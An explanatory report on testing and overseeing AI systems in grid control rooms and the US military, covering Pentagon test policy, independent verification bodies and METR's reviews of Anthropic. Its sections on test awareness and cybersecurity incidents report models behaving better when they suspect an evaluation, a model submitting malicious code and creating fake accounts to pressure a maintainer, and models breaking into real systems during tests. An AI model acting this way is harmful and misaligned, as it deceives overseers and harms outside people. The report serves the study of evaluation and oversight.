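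Ignoring good advice also leads to errors. In experiments by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues (2023), an AI system was more accurate than about two thirds of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not make the radiologists more accurate on average. They gave too little weight to the AI's findings compared with their own.

The grid company can measure both tendencies by planting known errors among the assistant's recommendations in simulated shifts, but it has to keep the errors rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked people to search cluttered images for a target. The searchers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. On an ordinary day the assistant makes fewer than one error in 40 recommendations. A drill with ten errors in an hour would therefore measure operators when they are far more alert than they will be at work.

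The catch rate may also change over the years as skills fade. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. After its introduction, doctors working without the AI found a growth in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4% before. The study was not randomised, so something else may have contributed. Still, the drop is a reason for the grid company to keep up the drills its assurance case calls for, in which staff work without the assistant.

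### Comparisons in service

Self-driving cars provide one of the largest public records of AI used in infrastructure. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues (2025), who work for Waymo, compared the crash record of its cars over 56.7 million driverless miles with that of human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused a suspected serious injury or death.

That average did not show how the cars behaved around stopped school buses, which account for so little of the 56.7 million miles that even a serious fault in handling them would hardly affect the total. By 20 November 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 times that Waymo cars illegally passed a stopped bus. Five were in November, after Waymo had told the district that it had updated the software. Waymo issued a recall in December.

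A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 exposed a weakness in the remote support for Waymo's driverless cars. The software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes requests confirmation from remote staff that it is safe to proceed. According to Waymo, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But so many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind, and stationary cars added to the congestion. A test of one car at one dark junction would probably have gone well. Storms strain the operators in the control-room example in the same way.

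Test results sometimes predict performance in use. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, researchers randomly assigned mammograms to the usual reading by two radiologists or to a process in which AI determined how many radiologists would read them. Earlier tests on stored images had suggested that AI could safely take over part of the work, and the trial's final results, published in 2026, support this. Cancers that appeared between screenings, which are often ones that a screening missed, occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, while the radiologists' reading work fell by 44%. Screening suits AI unusually well because the images are standardised, conditions change slowly and missed cancers are eventually discovered.

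A grid company could run a similar trial by switching its assistant on for randomly chosen days. Using the invented figures, a year would produce about 62 harmful actions on days with the assistant and 100 on days without it. But about 50 of the 62 would come from five or so storm days, so the result would depend heavily on which storms fell on days when the assistant was on. Ten companies running the trial together would learn much more in the same year, provided their storms differed.

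### Test awareness

Every comparison so far assumes that a system behaves the same way whether or not someone is testing it. This is true of an electrical transformer but may be false of a language model. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. An alignment evaluation checks whether a model behaves as people intend, often by giving it an opportunity to misbehave.

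If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its test results will be too favourable. Suppose the grid assistant skips a required safety check in 1% of cases when it suspects a test and in 10% when it does not. If it suspected a test in 96% of test cases, the measured rate of skipped checks would be 1.4%. If it suspected a test in only 5% of cases in service, the real rate would be 9.6%, about seven times as high.

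The 96% figure does not show that this happens, because a model can consider the possibility of a test and still act as it otherwise would. The figure also comes from scenarios designed to examine conduct, which may look much more like tests than a routine switching problem does. Recognising a test does not enable a model to solve a problem that is too hard for it, so test awareness threatens measurements of skill, such as whether the assistant calculates power flows correctly, less than measurements of conduct, such as whether it takes shortcuts or admits uncertainty. A model could still deliberately do badly on a test of skill, but there is no obvious reason why a vendor's product would.

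Suspecting a test can also make behaviour worse. In July 2026 AISI gave an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, a cybersecurity exercise on a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. AISI (2026) reports that in the most serious run the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI says no real-world harm resulted.

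Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the scenario in simulation. The model often concluded, with invalid justifications, that its targets were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar problems. A model in a control room might mistake a real emergency for a drill. A record storm, for example, would look unlike anything in its normal data and rather like something a tester had made up.

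Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this reflects improved training or awareness of being evaluated. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to think the situation is simulated. Good behaviour deserves less weight when the model seems to think this.

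The grid company can reduce the problem by removing clues, such as file names that mention a benchmark or line names that exist on no real grid. A better option, which most evaluators lack, is to run the assistant silently on live data. The inputs are then the same as in service, so the model cannot tell the test from real use. Engineers can then replay the same month in the simulator and compare the advice. If the assistant skips safety checks more often on the live data than in the replay, the company should not rely on simulator results for that kind of behaviour.

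## Whether military testing can keep pace with deployment

The grid company can run its assistant silently for a winter and wait for a storm. Military testers can seldom do the same, because the conditions they care about most occur only in war, when an enemy is trying to make the system fail. They have to learn what they can from test ranges, simulators and exercises. Since January 2026 the Pentagon has also aimed to deploy new commercial models within 30 days of their release. Whether it can test them properly at that speed depends on its methods and on how many testers it has.

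### How the Pentagon tests a system

Contractors and programme offices do developmental testing, and each military service has its own agency for operational testing. Live fire testing determines whether a system survives attack and whether its weapons do enough damage.

The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), oversees the last two kinds. Congress created the office in 1983 after a series of weapons failures, including malfunctions of the M16 rifle in combat, according to *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, an analysis by the watchdog group POGO. DOT&E approves test plans for the programmes on its oversight list and reports the results to Congress and the head of the Pentagon. It judges whether a system is effective in its mission, suitable for the troops who use and maintain it, and able to survive attack.

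Programmes qualify for the list if they are expensive, if Congress or the Pentagon's leaders take a strong interest in them, or if they provide a critical capability. A commercial AI model may cost too little to qualify on price, in which case its inclusion depends on someone recognising how much it matters.

### Manual 5000.101

In Manual 5000.101, which took effect on 9 December 2024, DoD (2024) adapted operational and live fire testing to AI. The method starts with four sets of data:

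| Dataset | Purpose | Who may see it | Equivalent for the grid assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Building the model | Developers and testers | Old control-room records |
| Validation | Checking how well the model is learning and adjusting its settings | Developers and testers | Similar records kept out of training |
| Test | Assessing the finished model | Developers and testers | The benchmark of 500 situations |
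| Independent test | Assessing performance in operation | Testers only | Storm situations that the vendor has never seen |

The independent set must not share any items with the other three. It has to represent real operations and include situations unlike those in the training data and some faulty inputs. Testers are expected to enlarge it over time.

Testers need to see the training data to tell how new their test is. The manual suggests measuring how much the test data differ from the training data and how closely they match the conditions of use. If the grid company's storm scenarios were old training records with the dates changed, a high score would be little evidence that the system could handle a new storm.

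Testing then moves outwards from the model:

1. **The model alone.** Testers may measure its accuracy, its stability and its resistance to attack. Training the same model twice on the same data can produce different results, so they have to allow for chance.
2. **The model inside the system.** Testers must run it on the hardware and software that troops will use, and consider whether compressing the model to fit has changed its behaviour. They must also examine what its errors would lead to.
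3. **The system with its operators.** Testers examine whether users can predict what the system will do, including when it leaves its operating envelope, and whether they notice and react when it does something unexpected.
4. **The system in service.** Testers watch for drift and support ways to switch the system off or return to an earlier version. The programme manager has to decide beforehand what will trigger new tests.

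The manual sensibly requires tests of the integrated system but lists tests of the model alone as things testers "may" do. A team that followed the manual would have a good chance of discovering that operators miss half of an assistant's errors in a storm. The manual sets no common pass mark, so the acceptable standard depends on each programme's own requirements.

### Generative AI and the British alternative

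The manual does not apply to "reinforcement learning, generative AI, and other advanced types of AI". Most leading language models fall under both of the named exclusions, because they are generative and developers train them with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. The manual suits the Maven of 2017, which learned to recognise objects from labelled images, but it doesn't cover Claude's work in today's Maven, the chatbots on GenAI.mil or the Agent Network that the Pentagon launched in June 2026.

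The law still requires operational tests of major programmes, and the Pentagon's general test rules still apply to these systems. But testers have to work out for themselves how to test the AI.

Leaving generative AI out of the manual was defensible in 2024, since a detailed procedure that didn't work could have given false confidence. DoD promised to update it when methods matured. In the introduction to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (March 2026), acting director Carroll Quade promises to "reexamine and overhaul" test policy, guidance and manuals. Quade's main aim is to support faster purchasing, and the introduction does not mention generative AI. The Pentagon's developmental testers have a similar problem, since the methods and tools they need are still emerging, according to *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, a page from the under secretary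 for research and engineering.

Britain's Ministry of Defence published its rules for dependable AI, Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), in November 2024. JSP 936 is mainly about responsibility, and it defines AI broadly enough to include generative models. Each defence organisation has to appoint a senior officer for responsible AI. Project teams have to assess ethical risks throughout a system's life and refer the most serious ones upwards, as far as ministers.

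A British team that wants to field a language model therefore knows whose approval it needs, but it still has to decide how many trials to run and what failure rate to accept. An American team has a detailed test procedure for an image classifier, but for a language model it has neither such a procedure nor a chain of approval designed for AI like the British one. Using the two documents together would work better than using either alone.

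### What agents do to a test

An AI agent chooses its own steps towards a goal and carries them out with software tools. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examines whether existing test methods work for agents that help commanders plan and direct operations. The researchers screened 26 documents, mostly from the US, British and NATO defence establishments, extracted 240 test practices, and interviewed about a dozen specialists.

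They then identified eight assumptions about the system under test that these practices rely on, and seven properties of agents that weaken those assumptions. The table pairs each of the first seven assumptions with the property that most undermines it. Several properties together undermine the eighth.

| Testers assume that | But an agent may |
|---|---|
| They can divide possible behaviour into classes and sample each | Invent actions that nobody listed |
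| They know what inputs the system will receive | Choose its own sources of information |
| The set of connected tools and systems is fixed | Connect to new ones after approval |
| Repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process | Let each step shape the next, so small differences grow |
| Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Remember past work and behave differently because of it |
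| The objective stays the same | Change its priorities as the situation changes |
| Tests of the parts are a guide to the whole | Pass work to other agents in ordinary language |
| A person can supervise the system | Act too fast, or change too much, for the person to follow |

The third problem also affects systems other than agents, such as Maven. Defense One reports that the military now uses Maven for logistics, supply chains and budget data as well as intelligence and operations. A test that covered every connection Maven had as a targeting tool would not cover its connection to budget data.

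One of the paper's scenarios involves an agent that develops campaign plans over many sessions. Two staffs who give it the same problem may receive different plans, even if neither has made a mistake. For example, if the agent takes 30 steps to write a plan and has a 1% chance at each step of going off in a new direction, about 26% of its plans will depart from the usual one. Testers can handle this by running the same problem many times and reporting how much the plans vary.

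Trials can provide less information when an agent remembers earlier ones, because their results may be correlated. By the 3/n rule, 300 independent trials without a failure would show that the failure rate is below about 1%. If testers instead ran ten sessions of 30 trials, with the agent remembering earlier trials in the same session and a correlation of 0.05 between results within a session, the 300 trials would carry as much information as about 122 independent ones, by the formula for related questions. With no failures, they would rule out only failure rates above about 2.5%.

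The testers could erase the agent's memory before every trial. The trials would then be closer to independent, but no staff officer would use the agent in that state. A better method might be to save the agent's memory at several points in a real exercise and start trials from copies of each. The testers would learn how much the agent's performance depends on what it remembers, but they would have to run the whole test several times.

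**Keeping evidence current.** In another scenario, an agent tracks the ships and aircraft around a naval task group and passes this information from one watch to the next. Suppose that on Monday the agent guesses that an unidentified contact is a fishing boat. On Tuesday the guess is still in its memory alongside confirmed sightings, and the new officer can't tell them apart. The agent may also use the guess to choose where to look next.

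A rule that requires new tests after each update would not apply, because nobody has installed a new version. Freezing the memory would keep the old results valid, but the navy bought the agent so that it would remember. Richard and colleagues conclude that some of the evidence has to be gathered while the agent is in service. They suggest monitoring its behaviour, remeasuring its performance at intervals, and fielding it in stages. Results would have an expiry condition, so commanders would in effect have to keep renewing the decision to use the agent. A named person or office would be responsible for any remaining uncertainty.

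They think testers may still be able to support narrow claims, such as that an agent is fit for one defined job, that its plans vary by a known amount, or that software blocks certain actions without authorisation. Such a block works like the grid company's interlock. The practices they reviewed don't support a broad claim that the whole system will behave well.

To check how an agent reached its answer, testers would have to read long records of its steps, and they may want another AI model to do this for them. Richard and colleagues cite research in which changing an agent's stated reasoning, but not its actions, raised an AI judge's false-positive rate by up to 90%. They recommend using AI judges to explore results and sort cases, but not for certification.

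The paper makes an argument about methods and includes no tests of agents. Its interviewees were recruited through personal contacts, and classified programmes may have solved some of these problems. The paper therefore does not show that military agents fail often, but it does identify what a contractor would need to explain before a commander could rely on a good test result.

### Cuts to the operational test office

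New methods need people to develop and apply them. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its civilian staff and eliminate any functions that were redundant or not required by law. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a June review, gives the number of authorised civilian posts in each part of the office:

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
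| Air | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* gives a higher figure for before the cuts, 126 posts with 106 filled, so the two counts may cover different groups. Both sources give 30 as the number after the cuts.

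The office also shortened its oversight list, from 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. According to Breaking Defense, some programmes had been cancelled or merged, and officials decided that others no longer needed oversight. Even with the shorter list, the number of programmes per civilian post rose from about three to nearly six in June 2025. By January 2026 the new posts would have brought it down to about four.

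Hegseth defended the cuts by saying that an internal review had found functions that did not support "operational agility or resource efficiency" and slowed the delivery of good systems to troops. He expected to save $300 million a year. In DOT&E's annual report, Quade makes the related argument that if contractors, developmental testers and operational testers share data and plan tests together, they can avoid repeating work and find faults while they are still cheap to fix. This is a good reason to reorganise testing but a weaker one for cutting the staff who check whether the combined tests are good enough, since people still have to review the data.

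GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes but also reduced the office's capacity. Staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, or ones in unfamiliar fields. They thought this made it more likely that troops would receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls. A halt to work on a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months.

Some staff worried that the services might use the "middle tier", a fast route for buying new systems, to avoid certain operational and live fire tests. GAO asked whether Congress needs to explicitly require oversight of these programmes. The Barrier Removal Board could also remove tests of language models that the law does not explicitly require, and Congress wrote most of its test laws before such models existed.

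The Pentagon sent GAO only technical comments on the June report, so it did not publicly dispute the main findings in that response. By then DOT&E had started analysing its workforce and workload at Congress's request.

### Three people for responsible AI

GAO's October 2026 report covers the Responsible AI Division in the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office. The division's job includes building trust in AI through testing and monitoring. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the division had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February 2026. By then the department had counted 378 uses of AI.

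GAO explains that the division provides guidance and the services carry it out, so three people do not have to test 378 systems. But the services had trouble coordinating, too. According to *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a summary of the report on the blog Bot Mutiny, the council where they discuss responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. It still has no charter. By April 2026 the Pentagon had yet to complete 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan for responsible AI.

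GAO also surveyed ten military services and agencies about one AI project each. Nine had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or had taken steps to do so. The Marine Corps reported that the Pentagon's responsible-AI tools were not available on classified systems. Manual 5000.101 depends on access to information about a model's data and design, but the Air Force said that companies' proprietary models lacked transparency about both.

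The Pentagon accepted both of GAO's recommendations, to give the council a charter and to address the division's staffing, according to Bot Mutiny. But officials had told GAO that the office was unlikely to fill the posts while it was reorganising. In August 2025 the Pentagon had made the office report to the under secretary for research and engineering. Andrew Mapes, one of the office's leaders, says in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that this has helped it "move much more quickly". The office may be delivering AI faster while the work of checking it falls further behind.

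As a rough calculation, suppose each of the 378 uses needed a two-week exercise with its operators for every new model, and four new models arrived each year. That would be 3,024 weeks of exercises a year, or full-time work for about 60 test teams. If only one use in ten were dangerous enough to need such an exercise, six teams could do it. Testing at the Pentagon's pace therefore looks feasible if someone first sorts the dangerous uses from the rest, but an understaffed office and a council without a charter are poorly placed to do that.

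### What the test office reported for 2025

In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, DOT&E approved 87 test plans and published 28 system evaluations. It could not reach a full judgement in ten of the evaluations because early fielding and early operational tests had not produced enough data. This suggests that a system's first users will not necessarily supply the data that tests missed.

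For the systems it could judge, the results were mostly worse than before:

| Judgement | Fiscal year 2025 | Previous nine years |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | 4 of 11 (36%) | 89 of 167 (53%) |
| Suitable | 3 of 13 (23%) | 77 of 159 (48%) |
| Survivable | 6 of 12 (50%) | 40 of 132 (30%) |

The samples are small. If each system still had a 53% chance of being effective, four or fewer out of 11 would pass about one year in five. The fall in suitability is harder to attribute to chance, which would produce a fall that large about 6% of the time, but the mix of systems also changes from year to year. These figures cover all kinds of equipment, with no separate result for AI.

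They do show why operational testing is worthwhile. Most of these systems had been through years of development, yet testers found only four of the 11 fully effective. It would be surprising if AI systems that arrived in 30 days did better.

The report has no chapter on Maven, although it has one on the Army's personnel and pay system. DOT&E also writes classified reports, so it may have tested Maven without publishing the results. The fiscal year ended five months before the strikes on Iran, so the report could not have included Maven's performance in that campaign.

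One of DOT&E's programmes could help fill this gap. It collects records of strikes, including mission reports and video, for the commands responsible for the Middle East and Africa. Analysts use the records to check the software that predicts a weapon's effects. If the Pentagon linked each record to the AI recommendation that led to the strike, analysts could also count how often the AI had identified the target correctly. They would still need a way to find the targets that the AI missed, and some strikes leave too little evidence to judge whether the AI was right.

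### Section 1533 and the virtual proving ground

Congress tried to create a common method for assessing AI models in section 1533 of the defence act for fiscal year 2026. The section requires a team from across the Pentagon, led by the chief digital and AI officer, and sets three deadlines:

- by 1 June 2026, the Pentagon had to establish the team;
- by 1 June 2027, it must have a framework for assessing AI models across the department, including standards for performance and procedures for testing;
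- by 1 January 2028, it must have assessed its major AI systems.

The framework could do for language models what Manual 5000.101 does for image classifiers. But even if it is on time, it will arrive almost 17 months after Hegseth's 30-day rule. The officer leading the work also runs the office that has struggled to fill its responsible-AI posts.

In its July 2025 Action Plan, the White House proposed a virtual proving ground at the Pentagon for AI and autonomous systems. The first step would be to work out what technology, locations, security and money it would need. The proving ground would suit the 30-day rule because testers could run a new model through thousands of simulated missions in a few days.

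In March 2026 testers were still asking for something similar. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources*, a chapter of its annual report, calls for investment in a credible synthetic range where autonomous systems can be tested with their real hardware and software in realistic conditions. It also identifies a need for more staff who understand data analysis and software integration, because the Pentagon cannot measure the risks of AI systems without them.

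Making the simulated enemy realistic will be the hard part. According to DOT&E, rival powers are developing weapons faster than the Pentagon can develop validated models of them. Some recent tests of electronic warfare equipment on ships had only two threat models that the intelligence agencies had validated. DOT&E rejected only two planning documents in fiscal year 2025, both because of a lack of resources for validating simulations.

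More computing power won't solve this. If the proving ground contains only two validated threats, a million successful missions will show only that an agent can deal with those two, and an enemy has a strong incentive to use a third. The Pentagon can prepare for the next model by validating threats and collecting independent test data before its release. It can then spend the 30 days running the tests and watching how troops use the system.

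## Who should run the tests and who should see the results

Hegseth could cut the Pentagon's test office because it belongs to the department whose purchases it judges. Other testers have similar weaknesses. They all need access to the system, people who understand it, and money, and whoever supplies these can influence what they test and publish. The grid company could rely on any of four kinds of tester:

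| Tester | Access | Expertise | Money | Incentive that distorts the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer or vendor | Full access to the model, little to the control room | Strong on models, weak on grids | Its own, usually ample | It profits if the product passes |
| Operator | Full access to the control room, little to the model | Strong on grids, weak on models | Its own, scarce at a small utility | It has already paid, and may be liable for failures |
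| Government body | What the law or an agreement provides | Specialists, if it can pay them enough | Public budget | Its political leaders may want quick adoption |
| Accredited independent organisation | What the law, a contract or the developer allows | A small pool of evaluators | Fees or a shared fund | It wants repeat business and continued access |

### What developers, operators and governments can find out

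A developer can search records that no outsider has. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 test transcripts with an AI agent. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. Staff found them in August while collecting material for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

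An outsider would have needed the company's help to run that second search, but the company might have missed the fourth incident if it had not been preparing records for an outsider. Outside expertise did not prevent mistakes either. One outside partner had built all four tests, and a misconfiguration connected the models to the open internet after they had been told they were in a simulation.

Operators see how people use a system but often can't see inside it. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Michigan's unemployment agency, which relied on a contractor, FAST Enterprises, for data about its own automated system. When the state's auditors asked for data, the agency failed to provide credible, complete and timely answers. The grid company should therefore write its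 right to logs and version records into the contract while it can still buy from someone else. The company also has a reason not to investigate thoroughly, because a study showing 124 harmful actions a year could be used against it in court.

A government body can test for a whole industry and has no product to sell, but it can still make mistakes. AISI's test of Claude Mythos 5 affected real people and organisations. The model had internet access because AISI allowed it as standard in such tests, a practice that Anthropic says has since ended. AISI reported the incident on 4 August 2026, and in October it and Anthropic published separate investigations. Because both published, outsiders can check each account against the other, including on why newer models behaved better, a point on which XenoSpectrum reported that they disagreed.

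Governments also change what they want from testers. The US administration that would fund central tests also wants a "try-first" culture. Kalkar and colleagues suggest it may be wise to protect the body that oversees evaluators from political shifts, budget restrictions and government salary caps.

### Independent verification organisations

Ian Reynolds of CSIS wanted universities and think tanks to help write tests because companies and agencies both have their own interests. Kalkar and colleagues, in their November 2026 paper, go much further and design a system around independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are licensed expert bodies that check whether an AI system meets stated requirements. All four researchers belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, so they have an interest in the field's growth.

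For the grid assistant, their system would work roughly like this:

1. Legislators decide which uses need independent verification, based on such things as how severe and reversible the harm could be.
2. The companies pay into a compulsory fund. Its administrator picks a qualified IVO, and the companies can object to a conflict of interest but can't choose a replacement.
3. The IVO writes a plan before it starts, naming the version, the use, the methods and the evidence it needs.
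4. It collects evidence from the developer, such as training methods and error data, and from the grid company, such as logs and incident records. An arbitrator settles disputes over access.
5. It reports what passed, what failed and what it could not assess. The companies can correct problems and have them retested.

"Insufficient evidence" would be a valid result in step 5, so a vendor could not pass by withholding evidence that would make it fail. A favourable finding would apply only to the version, users and conditions that the IVO examined, so a neighbouring utility that bought the same assistant could not rely on that finding.

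Kalkar and colleagues designed the fund to avoid repeating the failure of credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could try another. The agencies gave top ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages. AI companies today also choose and pay their own evaluators. Under the proposal, IVOs would be paid for completing agreed stages of work, whatever they found, and could not sell advice to the companies they evaluate.

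Money would not solve the shortage of qualified evaluators. The pool overlaps with AI companies' staff, and many people in both groups share friends and ideas about which risks matter. Kalkar and colleagues want to certify evaluators through proficiency tests, some of them hidden in routine work so that evaluators don't know which cases are real. The grid company would be testing its operators in the same way if it planted errors among the assistant's recommendations.

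The biggest practical problem is that IVOs could fall behind, as the Pentagon's security reviewers do. Leading AI companies release a new model about every two months, and each new version would need at least a review. Kalkar and colleagues leave open how often methods and requirements should be updated. Many of the institutions in their design, including the fund administrator and the bodies that would certify evaluators, do not exist yet.

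US states have started to build parts of the system, mostly for a different purpose. Illinois will require large frontier developers to have annual outside audits from 2028, but only for catastrophic risks. California will license independent verification organisations (IVOs) without requiring anyone to use them. Connecticut's voluntary pilot comes closest to covering the grid assistant, because up to five IVOs will assess AI systems against the state's risk standards.

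Kalkar and colleagues object to this focus on frontier models and catastrophes. They cite a draft bill from Anthropic under which the government would act only on an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from an AI-enabled biological weapon, cyberattack or loss of control. A line worker's death from bad switching advice would fall far below that threshold, and even a regional blackout caused by such advice might not fit any of the three categories.

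### Who controls the means of testing

An evaluator can be free of financial conflicts and still be unable to run a test without someone's permission. The other November paper, by Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, offers a way to analyse this. Their framework, PAAI, has four dimensions:

- **Power** has two parts. Design authority is control over what to test and how to score it. Infrastructure authority is control over the computers, data, funding and model access that the test needs.
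- **Access** covers the terms on which evaluators can use those resources, including how long they last.
- **Adequacy** is whether the evaluation is rigorous enough for its purpose and suits the place where people will use the system.
- **Independence** is whether evaluators can choose, run, publish and repeat their tests without needing anyone's approval.

Combining the two parts of power gives four situations. Adan and colleagues looked for them in twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025.

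| Situation | Controls design | Controls infrastructure | African projects | Grid equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive collaboration | No, or in part | No | 4 | The company gives its storm records to the vendor, which designs and runs the test |
| Dependent innovation | Yes | No | 5 | The company writes storm scenarios but runs them on the vendor's servers |
| Constrained independence | Yes | Yes, or in part | 3 | The company writes and runs its own tests until the budget runs out |
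| Execution without design | No | Yes | 0 | The company runs the vendor's benchmark on its own computers |

Only two projects reached a high level of independence, and both controlled design and infrastructure. One was a study of speech recognition in Kinyarwanda and Kikuyu by Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation. It used about 20 hours of grant-funded computing on advanced chips. The other, a South African study of sentiment in text, ran mainly on university hardware. No project that controlled only the design got beyond partial independence.

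This result is weaker than it sounds, as Adan and colleagues acknowledge. They define independence partly as the ability to run and repeat tests, so evaluators without infrastructure could hardly score highly. The twelve projects, found through public documents, are also not a representative sample. A lack of expensive hardware was not always the obstacle. One study of fetal ultrasound ran on a single consumer graphics card, but researchers in Barcelona designed it and did the analysis, while hospitals in five African countries supplied the scans.

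To see whether poverty explained the pattern, Adan and colleagues examined three joint tests by the International Network's member institutes, in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya marked answers in Kiswahili in the second exercise and wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing for the third, but there is no record of it running a model. There is no record of Canada running one either, so national income can't be the whole explanation. The documents don't show whether either country preferred not to run the models.

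In the third exercise, the automated graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan staff were well placed to notice errors in Kiswahili, but the leading institutes controlled the graders. A grid company could face the same problem if its engineers noticed that the vendor's grading program ignored work permits but they could not change the program.

### What METR could conclude about Anthropic

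METR's reviews of Anthropic show what outsiders can learn with privileged access, and how much of it reaches the public. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that catastrophic harm from its models is unlikely. Its section on misalignment relies on several claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed.

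*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is an October assessment for METR, based only on the internal version of the report. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk as of July had indeed been low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. That reason will stop applying as models improve. The reviewers gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

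The reviewers could judge whether the argument was coherent. They could also compare the two versions, and the examples missing from the public one led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested. But they could not tell from a report alone whether its data were complete. For example, someone who only read reports would never find the transcripts that Anthropic's first search had missed. The public learns that the withheld examples were unfavourable but can't judge how bad they were.

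Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact the review. Jurkovic and colleagues say that it redacted nothing and that their conclusions did not change during its checks. A company that can block publication may let only flattering reviews appear. This one was partly critical, which is some evidence that Anthropic didn't use its veto that way. In May, METR (2026) had published a harsher verdict on an earlier Anthropic report, finding that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk of AI automating research.

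The terms have since changed. Kanehiro Akinai (春夏冬, 2026), editor of a Japanese news site, reports that on 15 October Anthropic announced near-employee access for six METR staff, and that Anthropic has no veto over their risk analysis. Anthropic can still redact material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it, saying it wanted to withhold information that could help competitors. METR was free to state its main conclusions and to describe in general terms what was missing.

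Even a small omission can change the impression a reader gets. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI had sped up its research significantly, though not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

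SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it isn't, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it has granted. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to step aside. METR has still published criticisms, so these ties haven't silenced it, but it's unclear what it would have written without them.

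*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) offers a partial remedy. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can form their own conclusions and spot evaluators who are too friendly. She also thinks that AI companies' safety claims are mostly too vague to verify, and that outsiders would do more good by producing new evidence. Publishing evidence helps only as far as redactions allow, and in the November assessment outside scientists could not examine most of the key evidence.

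### The secrecy problem

Publishing a test lets developers train on it, but keeping it secret prevents anyone else from checking whether the questions are sensible and the answer key is correct. Sharing failure data also involves a trade-off. A list of the storm conditions in which the grid assistant gives bad advice would help every other utility that uses it, but it would also show an attacker when to strike. An enemy would gain even more from a record of which vehicles Maven fails to recognise.

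**Withheld tests with published methods.** The evaluator can publish how it wrote and scored the questions, along with a few examples, and keep the rest secret. It can also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the full test, a short code that would change if anyone altered a question. When the evaluator retires the test and releases it, outsiders can use the fingerprint to confirm that these were the questions used, and can check the answer key for errors.

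If the model runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor receives every test question, so the questions don't stay secret. The evaluator has to run the model on other machines or get the vendor to agree not to keep the questions. The evaluator also has to limit how many times a vendor can take the test. Suppose a vendor submits ten versions of the assistant, each with a true accuracy of 97%, and reports only the best score on the company's 125 withheld questions. If the versions' errors are unrelated, that score will average about 99%. Publishing every attempt would show that the reported score was the best of ten.

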